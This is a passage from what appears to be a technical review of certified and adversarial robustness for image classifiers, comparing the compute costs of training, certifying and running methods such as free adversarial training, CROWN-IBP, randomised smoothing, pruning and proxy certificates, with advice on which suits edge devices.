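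A CROWN-IBP teacher was almost useless for this purpose, with an average certified radius under smoothing of 0.064, compared with 0.065 for its student. Vaishnavi and colleagues attribute this to CROWN-IBP's stricter requirement that the network be correct everywhere in a region, not just on most noisy copies. CROWN-IBP also trains a network to handle changes much smaller than this noise. The test measured only smoothed certificates, so it doesn't show whether a student could inherit a certificate from bound propagation.

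Training a student to imitate a certified teacher's outputs probably isn't enough to make the student certifiable, because two networks can give the same outputs with very different bounds. De Palma instead trains the student on its own bounds and to match the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher, which needs no certificate. This significantly improved the best certified training methods for ReLU networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also uses adversarial training to help a certified student. Both papers aim for higher accuracy rather than smaller networks, but a large robust teacher could be used in the same way to train a student small enough for a device.

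## What does each method cost to train, certify and run?

Adversarial training and certified training use most of their computation during training. Randomised smoothing needs little computation for training, but certifying a single image takes thousands of passes through the network. Pruning can reduce the computation in each pass, but not the number of passes.

The table gives the number of passes for one CIFAR-10 image, using the settings from *HYDRA* where they apply. A forward pass computes the class scores and a backward pass computes gradients. Calculating bounds involves different arithmetic, so the table gives that computation as an equivalent number of forward passes.

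| Method | Training, per image and epoch | Certifying one image | Predicting one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 forward, 1 backward | No certificate | 1 forward |
| Adversarial, 10-step PGD | 11 forward, 11 backward | No certificate (the PGD test takes about 500 forward and 500 backward) | 1 forward |
| "Free" adversarial | 1 forward, 1 backward | No certificate (same test) | 1 forward |
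| Smoothing, stability training | 2 forward, 2 backward | 10,100 forward | 50 or more forward |
| CROWN-IBP | Bounds worth about 11 forward, then a backward pass through them | About 2 forward with IBP | 1 forward |
| MixTrain | 1 forward, 1 backward, plus full bounds for a few images per batch | Full bounds, worth hundreds of forward passes | 1 forward |

A developer who only wants to measure certified accuracy can certify the test images once, on a server. The device has to do this work only if every new image needs its own certificate.

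### Training

In 10-step PGD training, the attack accounts for 10 of the 11 forward-backward passes per image. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses each backward pass to compute gradients for both the pixels and the weights, then updates the perturbation and the network together.

One update to the perturbation makes a weak attack, so the method trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row and divides the number of epochs by $m$. With $m = 8$, for example, 200 epochs become 25, and each image still gets 200 forward and backward passes. Each new batch starts from the last perturbation of the previous one.

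The table shows their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 780 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Free, $m = 2$ | 816 | 91.5% | 33.9% |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 785 | 86.0% | 46.8% |
| Free, $m = 10$ | 785 | 83.9% | 46.3% |
| 7-step PGD | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.8% |

With $m = 8$, free training produced networks as robust as those from PGD training in about a seventh of the time. Clean accuracy falls as $m$ rises, partly because the network may forget earlier images while it trains repeatedly on one batch. The savings matter most on ImageNet, where Shafahi and colleagues trained a robust network in about two days on four GPUs, while two earlier teams had used 53 and 128 GPUs. Sehwag and colleagues used free training for their ImageNet experiments.

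Computing full bounds was a much bigger obstacle in 2018, when Wang and colleagues estimated that it took hundreds of times as long as a forward pass. For one CIFAR-10 residual network with about 32,000 hidden neurons, verifiable training needed around 300 GB of memory, compared with 7 MB for ordinary training. MixTrain avoids most of this overhead by computing bounds for only a sample of each batch. If computing a bound takes as long as 300 forward passes and training does this for one image in 50, the average overhead is 6 forward passes per image.

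The MixTrain paper reports that its method was 15 times faster than the best earlier verifiable training and 3 times faster than adversarial training. Both figures are averages over very different results. The first is based on how long the older method took to match MixTrain's certified accuracy. It took about 3 times as long on each of the three CIFAR-10 networks. The average is much higher because the older method still hadn't caught up after 24 hours in three of the four MNIST tests.

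MixTrain's large speed advantage over adversarial training depends on bounding only one image per batch. With that setting, MixTrain took 15 minutes on the small CIFAR-10 network, while adversarial training took 3 hours 15 minutes. Bounding 20 images per batch gave higher certified accuracy, but training took 2 hours 42 minutes. The adversarial baseline also looks slow, because it took about 18 times as long as ordinary training, and the usual seven attack steps should take only about 8 times as long.

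CROWN-IBP made it practical to bound every image. Zhang and colleagues measured these training times, using one consumer GPU for the first three networks and four for the last:

| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Earlier linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 12 minutes | 19 minutes | 40 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 23 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 hours |
| MNIST, medium | 17 minutes | 61 minutes | 45 hours |
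| CIFAR-10, large | 11 hours | 25 hours | Not tested |

Across all the networks timed, training with CROWN-IBP took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with IBP. The ratio is this low despite the backward bound's nine calculations per image because most runs use that bound only while the perturbation budget is growing, and GPUs handle it efficiently. The extra time should be greater for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where training used the bound throughout. It also rises with the number of classes, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 999 calculations per image.

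Xu and Singh report that training CACTUS for pruning takes 416 minutes, compared with 296 for SABR. Each CACTUS batch trains both the full network and a pruned copy. Training two separate SABR networks would take 592 minutes, so CACTUS saves time when a product needs two sizes, provided it is accurate enough at both.

### Pruning

HYDRA's mask search adds little to the total training time. Sehwag and colleagues pre-trained for 100 epochs, searched for the mask for 20 and fine-tuned for 100. Magnitude pruning skips the search, so HYDRA takes 1.1 times as long. ADMM's pruning step took 100 epochs, for a total of 300, or 1.36 times HYDRA's total.

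Using a robust loss at every stage takes far more compute than the search. With 10-step PGD, training for 220 epochs takes 2,420 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 100 for ordinary training without pruning. Fine-tuning a sparse network is no faster than fine-tuning a dense one unless the software can skip the zero weights.

### Certification and prediction

A network trained with CROWN-IBP predicts in one forward pass, and certifying the prediction with IBP takes about as long as two more passes. A device could therefore predict and certify every image in roughly three times as long as prediction alone takes. Networks trained with SABR or MTL-IBP predict just as quickly, but their best certified accuracies come from complete verifiers. These can take minutes per image, which is practical for a test set but too slow for a live camera.

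Smoothing is much slower. At the speeds Lin and colleagues measured in their 2026 paper on Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, *HYDRA*'s 10,100 passes per image would take a ResNet-110 about 1 second on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and about 9 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with its own GPU. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, even the much smaller SqueezeNet would need about 70 seconds. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on the A100 would take less than three hours, which is acceptable for a one-off measurement.

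Pruning helps less than one would expect from the pruning ratio. A certificate takes 10,100 passes through the network. If removing 99% of the weights makes each pass 100 times faster, a certificate takes as long as $10{,}100 / 100 = 101$ passes through the dense network. If each pass is only twice as fast on the available hardware, it takes as long as 5,050 dense passes.

### Why scattered zeros save less on real hardware

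Processors are fastest when they multiply dense blocks of numbers, because they can load neighbouring values together and apply the same operation to many of them at once. After 99% unstructured pruning, the remaining weights are about 100 positions apart on average. To skip the zeros, the processor has to look up each weight's position and fetch the matching input from a different part of memory. This can take longer than the multiplication.

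Storing the positions of the remaining weights also takes memory. The 153,000 weights left in *HYDRA*'s VGG-16 need 153 kB at 8 bits each. If they are scattered at random, recording their positions takes at least another 8 bits per weight, even with ideal compression. The total is then about 308 kB, which is a fiftieth of the dense 8-bit network's size instead of a hundredth. Many microcontrollers have less memory than that.

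Unstructured pruning doesn't shrink the intermediate results much either. The second convolutional layer of this network produces 65,536 values for a 32×32 image, which take up about 66 kB at 8 bits each.

The number of multiplications depends on which layers keep their weights. A convolutional layer reuses each weight at every position in its input, 1,024 times in VGG-16's first layer but 4 times in its last convolutional layer. HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer, so the multiplications also fall by about 99%. A method such as HARP can remove a different share from each layer. If it keeps more weights in the early layers, the network needs more computation at the same overall pruning ratio.

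Removing whole filters avoids most of these problems, because the remaining layers are smaller but still dense. HARP cut a ResNet-18 to a fifteenth of its original operations with little loss of robustness, so the resulting network is probably a better choice for a small device than one with 99% of its weights set to zero in scattered positions.

### Replacing the noisy passes with a calculation

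Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, published in April 2026 and aimed partly at edge devices, tries to avoid repeated passes through the network. Lin and colleagues run the network once on the original image and calculate how the network's internal features respond to small changes in the pixels. They treat this response as linear and use it to work out how widely noise would spread the class scores.

They then approximate the class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Drawing 100,000 samples from it is quick, because each sample for CIFAR-10 is only ten numbers. The share of samples in which the top class wins replaces the vote count in the usual radius formula. The table gives seconds per image, with 100,000 samples for both methods:

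| Hardware and dataset | Network | Standard smoothing | Laplace-Bridged Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 9.8 | 0.7 |
| A100, ImageNet | Vision transformer | 123.5 | 10.8 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 91.8 | 2.8 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, CIFAR-10 | SqueezeNet | 690.9 | 1.4 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, CIFAR-10 | ShuffleNet | 240.2 | 0.9 |

The method appears to give up the guarantee altogether, although Lin and colleagues describe the guarantee as formal. Its confidence interval accounts for random variation in the Dirichlet samples, but not for errors in the linear approximation or the choice of distribution. They prove a bound on the error from using a Dirichlet distribution when the class scores vary little, but that bound contains an unknown constant and is not used to calculate the radius. The linear approximation also assumes small noise, but noise with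 $\sigma = 0.5$ has an l2 length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image.

The results suggest that the error is very large. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 trained without noise, at $\sigma = 0.5$, standard smoothing certified 8.4% of images at radius 0 and 0.8% at radius 0.5. The figures reported for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing were 85.4% and 81.1%. Certifying a radius of 0.5 requires the correct class to win at least 84% of the noisy votes, but direct sampling could confirm even a simple majority for only 8.4% of the images.

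If both methods used the same network and test images, as the comparison implies, the calculated lower bound was too high for at least 72.7% of the images. Those certificates are not valid for the smoothed classifier, the only one the theorem covers. Unless someone can bound the approximation error, the method is at most a quick way to choose which images to certify by sampling.

### Proxy certificates

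*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) describes a method that needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee, as the paper acknowledges. A developer first runs full smoothing certification on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. The developer then sets a confidence threshold that the network rarely exceeds on noisy copies of the images that failed certification, with an allowance for attacks. For each new image, the device runs the network on one noisy copy and approves the prediction if the network's confidence is above the threshold.

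The device still needs a majority vote to choose the label, which takes 50 passes in the experiments. The total is 51 passes, about 39 times fewer than the 2,000 needed for the full smoothing certificate. If the device also runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image, the average rises to 829 passes at an l2 radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, only 2.4 times fewer than 2,000.

The table compares full certificates with the 51-pass version for an ImageNet ResNet-50 at $\sigma = 0.5$. The two accuracy columns count images that are both approved and correctly classified.

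| l2 radius | Full certificate, accuracy | Proxy, accuracy | Proxy, images approved | Proxy, false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 0.3% |

The proxy's accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. There is no proxy result at a radius of 0.75, where the full certificate still reaches 41.1%. For comparison, the two-billion-weight LipNeXt network certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of about 0.14 in a single pass, with a guarantee for each image.

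A proxy certificate guarantees only that the device approves a prediction changed by an attack for at most 5% of all images, on average. At a radius of 0.5, the device approves 29% of images, so the guarantee allows up to 17% of approvals to be false. The measured rate was about 1% of approvals.

The guarantee also assumes that the original images resemble the calibration images, and that an attacker can alter images but not choose which ones arrive. Otherwise, the attacker could send mostly the kinds of image that the proxy handles badly. Calibration with 500 images takes about a million passes. The device saves that many passes after certifying roughly 500 new images, but it would need a new calibration if the kind of images it receives changed.

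The experiments use full-size networks. If a network were pruned by 99% and sparsity gave its full theoretical saving, 51 passes would take about half the computation of one dense pass. Smoothing could then be practical on much smaller devices, if the weaker guarantee is acceptable.

### Which method suits which device?

An adversarially trained network with whole filters removed is probably the best choice for a camera or microcontroller that has to answer in one pass and doesn't need a proof. Free training or one-step training can make this practical for a team with few GPUs, but the finished network should still be tested with AutoAttack.

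CROWN-IBP is more suitable if the device must prove each answer as it gives it, but it lowers accuracy. *HYDRA*'s heavily pruned CROWN-IBP networks misclassified at least 40% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images. A device that uses integer arithmetic would also need bounds that account for rounding. There is little reason to choose MixTrain for a new system, since CROWN-IBP can bound every image with a reasonable amount of computation. CACTUS may be useful when one product has to run on several kinds of device, though its published results need checking first.

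Smoothing is better suited to a server or to rare, important decisions that can wait, because its higher certified accuracy requires thousands of passes per image. For monitoring a large stream of images, where a few false approvals do little harm, proxy certificates could remove most of that computation.
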